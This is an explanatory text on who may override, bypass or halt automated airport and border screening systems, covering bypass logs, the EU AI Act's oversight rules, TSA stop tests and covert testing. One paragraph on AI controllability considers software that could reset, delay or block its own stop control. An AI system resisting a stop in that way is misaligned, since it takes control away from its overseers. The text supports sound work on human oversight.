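Border officers had stamped passports for decades before April 2026. Counting a visitor's days from the stamps takes practice, because the limit is 90 days in any period of 180. A visitor might spend 40 days in the Schengen area from 1 May and 30 days in August, then arrive on 1 October for another 25. The total is 95, so the last trip is five days too long. If the first stay had begun on 20 April instead, its first nine days would fall outside the 180-day period by the end of the last trip, and that trip would be legal.

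A computer works this out at once, but an officer hired after April may never have done it by hand from stamps scattered over several pages. According to eu-LISA, carriers had to check passport stamps only until 6 October, so a country that went back to stamping after that date couldn't rely on airlines to read the stamps either.

The same happens at a security checkpoint when software takes over part of the search. Screeners who have spent two years judging marked objects suddenly have to find knives in unmarked images. Suppose the fallback runs twice a year and a fifth of the staff are on shift each time. The share who worked on neither occasion is:

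0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

Nearly two-thirds of the staff would go a year without screening unaided by the software. An airport can prevent this by running one lane without the software for an hour a day and rotating staff through it. The airport should choose a quiet hour, when slower screening won't cause a queue.

Staff who use a fallback too often get out of practice with the normal procedure. If a border post suspends biometrics every busy Saturday, its officers get plenty of practice with the short check but little with registration at full speed, which is the task the system was built for, and they are slow at it when the suspension ends.

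Spare equipment also decays. Batteries go flat, swabs for explosive traces pass their expiry date, and technicians take a part from the spare scanner to repair the one in daily use. Staff may start storing wheelchairs in the empty search room. Suppose a spare detector has a 2% chance of failing each month. If staff check it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the detector is broken when they need it is about:

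0.02 × 6 = 12%

With monthly checks, a fault lasts half a month on average and the chance falls to 1%.

An airport should count its fallback capacity by the people and equipment that are ready that day. If it takes 20 screeners to view every image at full speed and only 12 of those on shift have recent practice at it, a checkpoint that normally handles 1,100 people an hour can handle 660.

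## Who may override, and how the power is controlled

An airport has to decide who may order a fallback and who may use each of the other ways to overrule or stop the system. The choice should depend on what happens when that person makes a mistake. A baggage handler's needless emergency stop delays some bags, while a colleague may lose a hand if a technician restarts the belt too soon.

### Who may do what

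The table shows one workable division of authority. The law already fixes parts of it. For example, only a TSA officer may override an alarm on a US hold bag, and only the European Commission can withdraw an EU Stamp.

| Action | Who may take it | Second person? | Who may undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press an emergency stop | Anyone, including a passenger | No | A trained person at the machine, after inspecting it |
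| Hold a bag that the machine has cleared | Any member of staff | No | A screener, after a search |
| Dismiss an alarm | A certified screener, where the rules leave it to judgement | For the most serious alarms | Anyone with new evidence |
| Halt a lane because its detection seems faulty | Any screener on that lane | No | The duty security manager |
| Disable a function and start the fallback | The duty security manager | Yes | A manager who didn't do the repair, after a technician has tested the function |
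| Bypass a protective device for repairs | The duty security manager, at a technician's request | Yes, since one asks and the other approves | As above |
| Withdraw a function everywhere | The authority that approved it | Under its own procedures | The same authority |

Stopping has to be easy because the person who sees the danger is rarely in charge. A belt moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 30 metres in the minute it takes to phone a supervisor. Restarting requires more knowledge, because someone has to find out why the machine stopped, whether anyone is still reaching into it, and which bags have lost their clearance.

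Needless stops do delay passengers. At the checkpoint described earlier, where 1,000 people an hour arrive and 1,100 can get through, halting every lane for ten minutes leaves about 167 people waiting, and the queue takes 100 minutes to clear. Halting one lane out of ten for the same time adds about two people to the queue. Each button should therefore stop as little as is safe, so that almost anybody can have access to one. Managers shouldn't reprimand staff for an honest mistake, because staff who have been reprimanded will hesitate the next time they see a sleeve near the rollers.

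### When two people should approve

A second approver helps when one person's mistake could remove protection and waiting is safe. Suppose one in 50 requests to disable a function is unjustified, and a second manager who examines each request properly catches 80% of the unjustified ones. The share of requests that are unjustified but still approved falls to one in 250. If the second manager signs without looking, the share stays at one in 50, and each manager may believe that the other has checked.

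Waiting for a second manager before disabling the software is dangerous when the faulty function is still clearing bags. If a lane handles 150 bags an hour and the second manager takes 20 minutes to arrive, 50 bags pass through suspect software. The solution is to separate halting the lane from disabling the software. One screener halts the lane immediately, so no bags are released, and two managers then decide whether to reopen it with the software off and screeners viewing every image.

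The rule also has to work at any hour, because the lane stays closed when nobody answers. If the rule names one manager, who answers the phone within ten minutes 90% of the time, one request in ten stalls. Allowing either of two such managers to respond reduces that to one in a hundred, provided they answer independently.

Requiring two signatures for an override gives little protection if the signers are colluding. The duty roster should therefore determine the second approver, so that the person requesting the override can't choose a friend.

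### Bypass control in the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have long experience of switching off protection while they keep running. For example, a safety system might shut down a reactor when the pressure gets too high, and technicians occasionally have to disable the pressure sensor to test it. Plants that follow IEC 61511, the international standard for such safety systems, typically require each such bypass to have a named approver, a stated reason, a substitute protection, a visible status, a time limit and a check that the original protection has been restored.

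All six would suit a baggage line. Suppose a photocell stops the belt if an uncleared bag ends up on the line for cleared bags. It now stops the belt every few minutes for no reason, and a technician asks to disable it until a replacement arrives.

The security manager should approve overrides, not the baggage manager, who is under pressure to avoid flight delays. Requiring a stated reason lets the approver ask whether anyone has tried a simpler fix, such as cleaning the lens.

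In place of the automated check, an officer could stand at the belt and compare each bag's tag with the list of clearances. But at 400 bags an hour, a bag arrives every nine seconds, and nobody can keep up that pace for long. The line has to run more slowly or a second officer has to help.

A lamp at the belt and a line on the control-room display show that the photocell is off. Without them, the evening shift may not know about a bypass approved at lunchtime. When the bypass reaches its time limit, the belt should stop. If the bypass continued, the limit would have no effect, and if the photocell came back on by itself, staff might rely on a sensor that still didn't work. To verify the repair, the technician sends an uncleared test bag down the line and checks that the belt stops.

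A bypassed X-ray interlock needs a different substitute safeguard because the bypass endangers people near the machine. If a technician has to measure the beam with a panel open, the lane stays closed, a barrier keeps others away, and the technician carries a radiation monitor and has a way to shut off the beam. No bag that passes through while the interlock is bypassed may be cleared.

Short bypasses add up. Two hours a week is:

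2 ÷ 168 ≈ 1.2% of the year

If the photocell itself is out of order 0.1% of the time (an assumed figure), its faults leave the line unprotected for about nine hours a year, while the bypasses leave it unprotected for 104, about twelve times as long. Buying a photocell that fails half as often would cut the unprotected time by four or five hours a year, while halving the bypass time would cut it by 52. Technicians can also do the work when no bags are moving, so that the bypass doesn't reduce protection.

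Overlapping bypasses are worse, because the approver of one may be counting on the device that another has disabled. If a line has five protective devices and each is off for two hours a week at unrelated times, at least two are off together for about:

10 pairs × (2 ÷ 168)² × 8,760 hours ≈ 12 hours a year

In practice, bypasses cluster on maintenance days, so they would overlap more than if they were spread evenly. The approver therefore needs to see every bypass in force. Somebody should also count renewals, because a four-hour bypass that managers have renewed ten times is in effect a design change and needs a proper risk assessment.

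### What to write in the log

For the photocell, a complete record might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who | The technician who asked, the security manager who approved, and the officer who watched the belt |
| What | Photocell beyond the diverter on line 2; the line runs at half speed |
| Why | Repeated false stops from a scratched lens; replacement due at 3 p.m. |
| Duration | Approved from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m.; restored and tested at 3:40 p.m. |
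| Affected bags | 533 passed; 531 matched a clearance and two went to the inspection room |
| Review | A manager from another shift checks the record within a week and orders a spare |

The log's entry on affected bags is easy to leave out and is the hardest to reconstruct. If the airport later learns that the officer was using an out-of-date list, it has to find all 533 bags, and it can do that only if the log includes their tracking numbers.

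The computer should record the names and times automatically. People who can approve a bypass shouldn't be able to edit the log, and a correction should appear as a new entry beside the old one.

Managers can review every bypass but not every dismissed alarm. Suppose an officer improperly dismisses five alarms in a month and reviewers check a random tenth of all dismissals. Even if they recognise every bad one they see, their chance of finding at least one is:

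1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Reviewers improve their odds by also looking for patterns, such as one officer repeatedly dismissing alarms for the same traveller.

### Misuse by insiders

An officer could dismiss an alarm for an accomplice, and a supervisor could deliberately leave a function switched off. A log helps investigators afterwards, but it is better to remove the insider's choice beforehand. An accomplice can join a corrupt screener's queue if each lane has its own screener, but if images go at random to 40 officers in a shared viewing room, that screener has a 1 in 40 chance of receiving the accomplice's image. Requiring a further examination after every explosives alarm removes the choice altogether, an advantage that the experiments on screeners did not measure.

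Pressure from management is probably a more common problem than criminal misuse. A manager whose performance review depends on punctual departures will find reasons to approve a bypass, so the approver should report to the head of security. Staff shouldn't share passwords, because the log then can't show who used the override, and an employee's codes should stop working within hours of their leaving the job.

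### Commands from a distance

Remote control saves time when many machines have the same fault. Frankfurt runs APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners. A technician who spent ten minutes at each one would need more than eight hours to switch off a faulty version. A central command could do it in seconds, but a mistaken or malicious command could switch off a working version just as quickly.

A remote operator can reasonably halt a scanner or make it send more bags for a search. But someone at the site should have to confirm any command that reduces protection, such as one that lowers the sensitivity or restores automatic clearance, and any reset of an emergency stop.

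Halting scanners as a precaution can do harm, since stopping 50 at once would close the airport's checkpoints. Unless the fault is urgent, the operator should start with a few lanes and confirm that the fallback works there. Each command should include the sender's identity and an expiry time. A lost connection should never cause a scanner to switch anything off, and the scanner should keep its last approved settings. Suppliers should have remote access only while the airport has work for them to do.

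When the European Commission withdraws an EU Stamp, it issues a legal order, and the airports switch off the equipment themselves. This is slower than an electronic command, but someone at each site sees what is about to stop.

### Software and its own stop control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in how they work. It covers observing a system's state, changing that state, and transferring control between the system and a person. At a checkpoint, staff would need to be able to see whether APIDS is active, switch it off, and hand its part of the search over to screeners.

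No public account appears to describe a deployed screening system that can reset, delay or block its own stop control. The uses that agencies publicise involve recognition. For example, a paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, cites the automatic detection of prohibited items in carry-on bags as part of the TSA's work with AI. Public accounts omit many technical details, so the lack of a description is weak evidence that no such system exists. The hardware rules are stronger evidence, at least for US cabinet scanners, where opening a door must physically disconnect the X-ray supply whatever the software is doing.

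Software can trigger a stop, as it does when an uncleared bag ends up on the wrong belt. This is useful as long as only a person can reset the stop. The detection computer should also have no part in the stop circuit.

Turning off a software function is less certain to work than cutting power. Someone who disables APIDS probably does it through a settings menu and relies on the software to carry out the command. Staff should use a test image to confirm that the function is off in every lane where it should be.

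### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be designed for human control. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Suppliers must provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

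The power to reverse an output covers clearances as well as alarms. It doesn't entitle every screener to dismiss every alarm, because the organisation using the system chooses who oversees it. A rule that sends flagged bags to a further search seems compatible with Article 14, since a person still makes the final decision and has better evidence for it.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. For a border system that matches faces, it could be a return to manual passport checks. For a baggage scanner, the belt has to stop and the route past it has to close, so that unscreened bags can't get through. The article's purpose is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bomb in an unscreened bag threatens health and safety.

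Article 14 also contains a two-person rule. It applies to remote biometric identification, for instance a camera that picks a wanted person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer confirms 5% of false matches and 95% of true ones, and their errors are independent. Both reviewers then confirm:

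false matches: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

true matches: 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

A second reviewer cuts wrongful stops to one twentieth, but roughly doubles the share of wanted people who are missed. The requirement for a second reviewer doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border guards are the most likely users of cameras that look for wanted people at an airport, so the exception could remove the second reviewer in many of the cases where travellers would benefit from one.

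The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the supervising authority without undue delay. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for disputes, since US watch-list appeals once took nine months on average.

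Sometimes an authority outside the organisation can stop a system's use. Police who use biometric software to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use.

### Why aviation security takes another route

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI in airport security scanners. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk products covered by the laws in Section A must meet the Act's own requirements, while those covered by the laws in Section B remain under the rules of their sector. Section B includes Regulation 300/2008, the basic EU law on aviation security. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section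 B products, and Article 14 isn't among them.

Article 102 links the Act to Regulation 300/2008 by adding a sentence to the regulation. Under that sentence, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "into account" when it adopts detailed rules on the specification, approval and use of AI security equipment (European Commission, *Article 102*).

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 102 Amendment to Regulation (EC) No 300/2008*, part of the law firm's guide to the EU AI Act, pairs the article with recital 49, which explains why the Act works through existing aviation security law. According to the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the aim is to respect each sector's technical and regulatory specificities without interfering with its existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement. A scanner already needs an EU Stamp.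 A second, separate approval might require a button that dismisses any alarm, while aviation rules prohibited screeners from using it on explosives alarms.

This arrangement gives a weaker guarantee, because the Commission could take Article 14 into account and still adopt something milder. Article 102 also refers only to the part of the Act that contains the design requirements. It doesn't carry over the duties in Article 26 to suspend a risky system and keep its logs, which are in the next part. Aviation law does, however, have its own rules on staff training and on suspending equipment.

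Baggage conveyors are also subject to machinery law. A camera with AI software that stops the belt when it detects an arm would probably count as a "safety component", which the amended Act defines partly by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. Software that only speeds up the queue wouldn't count on that ground. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B too, but they require the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation security, the European Union expects sector laws to adopt such requirements "in due course" and sets no date.

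After the amendments, the main dates are these.

| Date | What applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 102, for new rules on aviation security equipment | APIDS |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Software that assesses the risk posed by a traveller at the border |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk products under Annex I, directly for Section A and through sector law for machinery | A camera that stops a conveyor |
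| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | A border agency's existing risk software |
| 31 December 2030 | Final date for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems | Any AI in the Entry/Exit System |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the last date and shows that the second was originally 2 August 2026. Other high-risk systems on the market before the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers further units of the same model, so a supplier could keep selling an old design. People are likely to disagree about whether retraining a system counts as a significant design change.

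### The US memorandum and the DHS inventory

In the United States, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) applies the strictest of these rules to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety. It can qualify even if a person oversees the decision.

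An algorithm that clears hold bags by itself seems to fit that description. But the memorandum doesn't count software as AI if people wrote all the rules that define its behaviour, so it might not cover an older explosives-detection algorithm with fixed density thresholds. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system.

Agencies must ensure suitable human oversight and intervention for high-impact AI and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Vought recognises that some safety mechanisms have to act at once and can't practicably wait for human approval. An interlock that cuts an X-ray beam is one example. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these practices, and must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't comply. For a scanner, that presumably means having the fallback ready before switching off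 the algorithm.

An agency can waive a requirement through a procedure similar to bypass control. The agency's chief AI officer must personally make the decision, give written reasons based on a risk assessment of that system, and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. Unlike a refinery's bypass procedure, the waiver rules don't require a substitute protection, even though a waiver can run for a year before it must be recertified.

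The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the TSA and CBP, published an updated inventory of its AI in July 2026, about three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) counts more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and reports that DHS has generally filled in the sections on risk management. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, asked what had happened between April and July to the uses that had earlier lacked this information. Those uses may have had safeguards that DHS hadn't yet published or been running without any.

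CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact. It published no justification and deleted its earlier entries on the tool's risk management. An agency may well have good reasons for such a change, but outsiders cannot check those reasons once the old entries are gone. A log that keeps earlier entries beside the corrections would avoid this.

The TSA, by contrast, raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact, the only use in the update to move up. The tool went live on 11 June. DHS described its safeguards but listed an appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained. FedScoop doesn't explain what Answer Engine does, so it is hard to judge how likely that is. If its answers can influence whether a passenger flies, the passenger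 needs a person to appeal to, even if an officer formally makes the decision.

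## Testing overrides and shutdowns

An officer with the authority to stop a scanner also needs a stop button that works. Airports have to test that the button stops the scanner, that nothing unscreened gets through during the stop, that staff use the button correctly, and that service resumes without any lost records. A stop can pass the first test but fail the last if, for example, the belt halts within a third of a second but the computer has no status for one of the suitcases after the restart.

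### How a stop or an override can fail

Before testing, engineers usually carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists each possible failure with its possible causes, its effects, how it would be detected and how to respond. A short one for a hold-baggage line might look like this.

| Failure | Possible cause | Effect | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the emergency stop and the belt keeps moving | A relay has stuck | A trapped person stays trapped | Press every button regularly, with bags on the belt | Keep the line closed until technicians have repaired it, and add a second relay |
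| An officer dismisses the alarm on one bag, but the system clears another | Two bags have swapped places on the belt | A flagged bag goes to the aircraft | Compare each decision with where that bag went | Find the bag, and cancel clearances whenever tracking breaks |
| The line returns from test mode with a test setting still on | Someone skipped a step | Real bags get invalid results | Send through a test bag with a known result | Stop the line and rescan every bag since the test |

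A failed stop is the most frightening of the three failures but the easiest to discover, because the person who pressed the button can see the belt still moving. The other two give no sign, so most testing should look for failures that nobody would notice in daily work.

Engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. In a made-up example, a swapped clearance gets 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 and a belt that jams every day gets 4 × 9 × 5 = 180, but only the swapped clearance could put a bomb on a plane. Anyone who ranks failures this way should also look at severity separately.

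### Acceptance tests on a US baggage line

A new US hold-baggage system must pass a series of acceptance tests before it screens passengers' bags. The TSA describes them in an appendix to its 2015 baggage guideline. The first tests use a few bags, and the last stage is a month of real operation.

In the emergency-stop test, the testers send at least ten bags to the scanner, seven clear and three suspect. They trigger a stop when there are bags entering, inside and leaving the machine. They test the scanner's own stop and the conveyor's stop separately.

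When testers stop the scanner, the X-rays must go off immediately, the scanner's belts should halt, and the conveyor should send no more bags. When they stop the conveyor, the scanner should hold its bags instead of pushing them onto the stopped belt. Afterwards, the testers compare the number and status of every bag with the scanner's records. They repeat these tests on every scanner line.

The TSA makes an exception for one scanner model, the L3-6600, which is known to push bags onto the stopped conveyor in some circumstances. Testers record this as a safety deficiency but don't fail the system for it. An airport whose system passes should still read the list of deficiencies, because anyone working at that scanner's exit needs to know that a bag may come out after the conveyor stops. The TSA grants no waivers from the rule that bags must enter the scanner one at a time.

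Another test checks whether the line stops a misrouted bag. The testers force a suspect or untracked bag onto the line for cleared bags, or simulate one by blocking a photocell. The line must halt and alert TSA staff. The testers repeat this at every point where cleared bags separate from the rest, with the diverter in each of its modes, because a safeguard could work in the normal mode but fail in one that staff use only when something has broken.

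Testers check alarm dismissals by having the officer delay responding. In one run, the officer never responds, and the testers check where the bag goes. In another, the officer clears the bag just before time runs out, and the testers check that the clearance reaches the conveyor system and is recorded correctly.

For one series of scanners, the testers also send ten suspect bags in a row to one officer, who takes 80% to 90% of the available time on each. The testers must report any clearance that the conveyor system accepted after the bag had passed the last decision point.

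The inspection room has its own fallback, in which a printer lists each bag's number and status so that staff can take bags off the line at a single location. The testers switch on this fallback while bags are waiting, remove several bags, and check that officers can still call up the X-ray images from the printed details. They then switch it off and process the remaining bags normally, which also tests the return to service.

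Later tests use at least 100 bags per scanner, or 250 for the fastest models. In one test, officers leave 1% of bags without a decision. Staff may clear jams but not prevent them, presumably because preventing them would make the system look better than it is.

The final stage lasts at least 30 days, counted from when the line first handles 85% of its normal daily volume. The airport sends weekly data, and the TSA's contractor normally returns for at least three days to compare the data with how the line performs. The contractor can then recommend ending the trial, extending it or changing the system's operational status.

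### Into test mode and back

Scanners also need a short test every day. The TSA's guideline includes an example from Rogue Valley International–Medford Airport in Oregon, where staff turn a key switch beside each scanner to "test" and feed in a standard test bag. They may not screen passengers' bags until the scanner passes. If it fails twice, they must notify a supervisor. Once it passes, they leave the switch on "test" and put the key away until the line opens.

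The daily test checks that the scanner can still produce a proper image, but not that the stop cord works or that the diverter sends a flagged bag the right way.

Switching between screening and test modes can cause errors if passengers' bags are on the screening line. The TSA requires controls that let an operator interrupt the flow, test the scanner and resume screening without losing track of those bags or restarting the whole system. On scanners with a continuous flow of bags, acceptance testers switch to test mode while ten bags are entering, inside and leaving the machine. They run at least three image tests, return to normal mode and finish processing the original ten. They report any bag that the system handled insecurely and any fault that required a restart.

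Maintenance creates a similar problem for the log. A technician repairing a photocell may trip it 30 times in an hour, which would appear in the ordinary statistics as 30 misrouted bags. The TSA's limit at 400 bags an hour would be two. Switching off event logging during maintenance would keep these false events out of the statistics, but the log would then have no record if a technician disabled a safeguard and forgot to restore it.

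It is safer to keep logging and mark the entries as maintenance. The performance statistics can exclude these entries, while a separate maintenance record keeps the same details as for any other bypass. The computer should apply the mark automatically when someone turns the key switch, so nobody can relabel a real incident afterwards.

Normally no passengers' bags should go through during the work. If any did, they belong in the ordinary statistics as well.

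### Checking a line that is already in use

An airport can't easily repeat the full acceptance tests once passengers depend on the baggage line. In one test, the testers fill the conveyors with bags from the inspection room back to the scanner or beyond, until everything stops. Doing this on a busy morning would halt the flights that the line serves.

The TSA's later audits therefore start with data that the system already collects, such as jams, lost bags and activations of the safeguard against misrouting. The auditors recommend further tests at the airport only when needed to diagnose a problem. This is much less disruptive, but it provides no data on a stop button that nobody has pressed for a year.

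Airports can fill that gap with spot checks at quiet times. If a baggage hall has 40 stop buttons and cords and staff test one every night, they test each one every 40 days, and a fault stays hidden for 20 days on average. Staff can do the test just before the line closes, with a few test bags on the belt, to also check whether the bags keep their status.

Drills have to include people who don't know what will happen. A supervisor might tell a screener without warning that the software in lane 3 has stopped finding knives, then time how long it takes to halt the lane and start the fallback. The first drill often reveals a mundane problem, such as a phone number that no longer works.

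Any change to the software can make earlier test results obsolete. The TSA requires airports to submit proposed changes to a baggage system's control code for approval, and someone it designates tests the changed system. Updates to the detection software should go through the same process. Even if an update concerns only the images, the airport needs to check that the software's alarms still reach the conveyor.

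Staff can also hide a fault by resetting it. At Medford, they may try up to three resets, then switch the scanner off and on, and notify a supervisor only if the fault persists. They have to note the original fault code. A fault that disappears after every reset may still be getting worse, so someone should check how often the same code comes back.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Even a long series of successful tests leaves room for a surprisingly high failure rate. If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

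(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table uses the exact formula.

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rates above this are excluded |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A stop that works in all sixty trials could still fail almost one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand times takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or more than eight years at one a night. If it fails once during those trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 0.16%. Engineers who then repair the stop can't discard the failure and keep the 2,999 successes, because those came from the system before the repair.

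The TSA's emergency-stop test uses as few as three suspect bags, so it is weak statistical evidence. It is still useful because many faults are in the design and appear every time. If the software loses a bag's status whenever the belt stops, one test will reveal it, but such a small test will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 500 stops.

The month of real operation helps with common events. If a line handles 3,000 bags a day (an invented figure) and 5% raise an alarm, there are 4,500 alarms in 30 days. If none of those bags goes the wrong way, the upper bound is:

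3 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 0.07%

This assumes that someone would have noticed a misrouted bag. But the same month may include only five emergency stops, and even if all five work, the upper bound on their failure rate is still 45%. Airports therefore most need deliberate tests for events that rarely occur in daily work.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of real use. Suppose one of 20 scanners has a stop button that never works. If testers choose one scanner at random and press its button 60 times, there is a 95% chance that they choose a working one and record 60 successes. If they instead press the button three times on each scanner, they are certain to find the broken one.

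Test results can vary with operating conditions as well as between machines. A stop may take longer on a full belt than on an empty one, and a fallback that works at noon with a full team may fail at 5 a.m. Testers learn more from 60 trials spread over different machines, loads and shifts than from 60 repetitions of the easiest case.

### Covert tests of people and machines together

The tests so far mostly involve people who know they are taking part. In a covert test, an inspector tries to get a prohibited item past staff who think they are dealing with an ordinary passenger. This tests the machine, the officer's decision and the search together.

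In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had got weapons or explosive materials through US checkpoints 95% of the time, a figure Good Morning America repeated two years later. This press figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests there were and how well the inspectors had hidden the items.

The department's inspector general confirmed weaknesses in a later round of tests but published no failure rate. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reports vulnerabilities in both the equipment and the screeners' ability to identify and resolve potential threats. The full findings are classified, but members of Congress called them "disturbing", according to Smith (2017) in *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. The inspector general's eight recommendations were also secret.

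The same office has covertly tested hold-baggage screening. HSToday reports that the office found weaknesses in the technology, the procedures and how well officers followed them. The TSA agreed with the office's three recommendations, which are not public either.

A combined result shows how well the checkpoint works but not what to fix. Suppose the machine flags 90% of test items, officers send 80% of those for a search, and the search finds 80% of what reaches it:

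0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 58%

The checkpoint misses 42% of the items, although no single stage looks terrible. A success rate of 5%, as reported for 2015, could mean that one stage failed almost every time or that each of the three worked only 37% of the time. If officers dismiss too many true alarms, a more sensitive scanner won't help much and may lead them to dismiss even more. Testers therefore need a record of each item, including whether the machine raised an alarm and who cleared it.

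The weaknesses that tests reveal also have to be fixed. The TSA runs its own covert tests, and in 2015 it found deficiencies in how it ran them. GAO later observed 26 of these tests. According to HSToday, GAO found that the TSA was running them better but that a new process for addressing the weaknesses they revealed hadn't fully worked. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified report from January 2019, leaves out the test results, so outsiders can't judge how serious those weaknesses were.

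Covert testers should also run tests during a fallback, because they can learn little on a normal day about how well screeners work without their software. The testers need a way to call off the exercise if it starts to make a real emergency worse.

### What to measure

Airports can follow overrides and shutdowns with a few measures, but each is easy to count in a misleading way.

| Measure | What to count | What can mislead |
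|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Seconds from the first sign of danger until the belt or beam is off | Starting the clock only when someone presses the button |
| Items unaccounted for | Bags whose location or status nobody can establish after a stop | Comparing totals instead of tag numbers |
| Wrong overrides | Share of reviewed overrides that an independent reviewer judges mistaken | Reviewing only those that led to a complaint |
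| Time on fallback | Hours without the function, and how many people or bags that affected | Leaving out planned maintenance |

When testing how long a belt takes to stop, the slowest results matter more than the average. If nine stops take 0.3 seconds and one takes 3 seconds, the average is 0.57 seconds, which looks acceptable. But during the 3-second stop, a belt moving at 0.5 metres per second could pull an arm up to 1.5 metres. The officer's reaction time can be longer still. If an officer needs four seconds to reach the button, a second button nearby would save more time than a better brake.

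After every stop, staff should check each bag by its tag, and no items should be unaccounted for. Staff should also record how long it took to account for every bag, because the line can't safely resume until then.

Wrong overrides are hard to count because the reviewer usually has only the image. Sampling adds uncertainty. If officers dismiss 6,000 alarms in a month and a reviewer finds no mistakes in a random 300, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, so there could be about 60 wrong dismissals that month. Test images with a known answer are more reliable, though officers may recognise them if the airport uses the same ones too often.

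Testers should report separate error rates for the alarms that officers dismiss and the clearances that they override. An airport has a serious security problem if 2% of dismissals are wrong, but officers may be doing their job well even if 90% of the bags they stop on their own initiative turn out to be harmless.

### Why fewer overrides can be worse

A manager who sees many overrides may set a target to reduce them. Suppose officers stop 100 cleared bags a month because something looks odd, and find a prohibited item in four. The manager counts 96 mistakes and asks for no more than 50 stops a month. Because the officers can't tell beforehand which bags are harmless, they are likely to give up some of the stops that would have found prohibited items. If they give up half of those, they miss two prohibited items a month.

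A target for fewer emergency stops is more dangerous, because staff can meet it by pulling out jammed bags while the belt is still running and may lose a finger. Managers can likewise meet a target for less time on fallback by switching the software back on before anyone has found the fault.

Reducing overrides makes sense if the airport removes the reason for them. An algorithm that stops flagging cheese, for example, will lead to fewer dismissed alarms without making screeners hesitate to override the machine. To tell whether overrides fell because the algorithm improved or because screeners became hesitant, the airport has to measure the overrides that should have happened but didn't. Those can't be found in the log, so the airport needs planted cases, such as test bags with a visible weapon that the machine has been set to clear.

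Suppose officers stop 40 of 50 bags with weapons and five of 50 harmless ones. After the airport introduces a target, they stop only two of the harmless bags. This is progress if they still stop 40 of the bags with weapons. If they now stop only 25, the airport should abandon the target.
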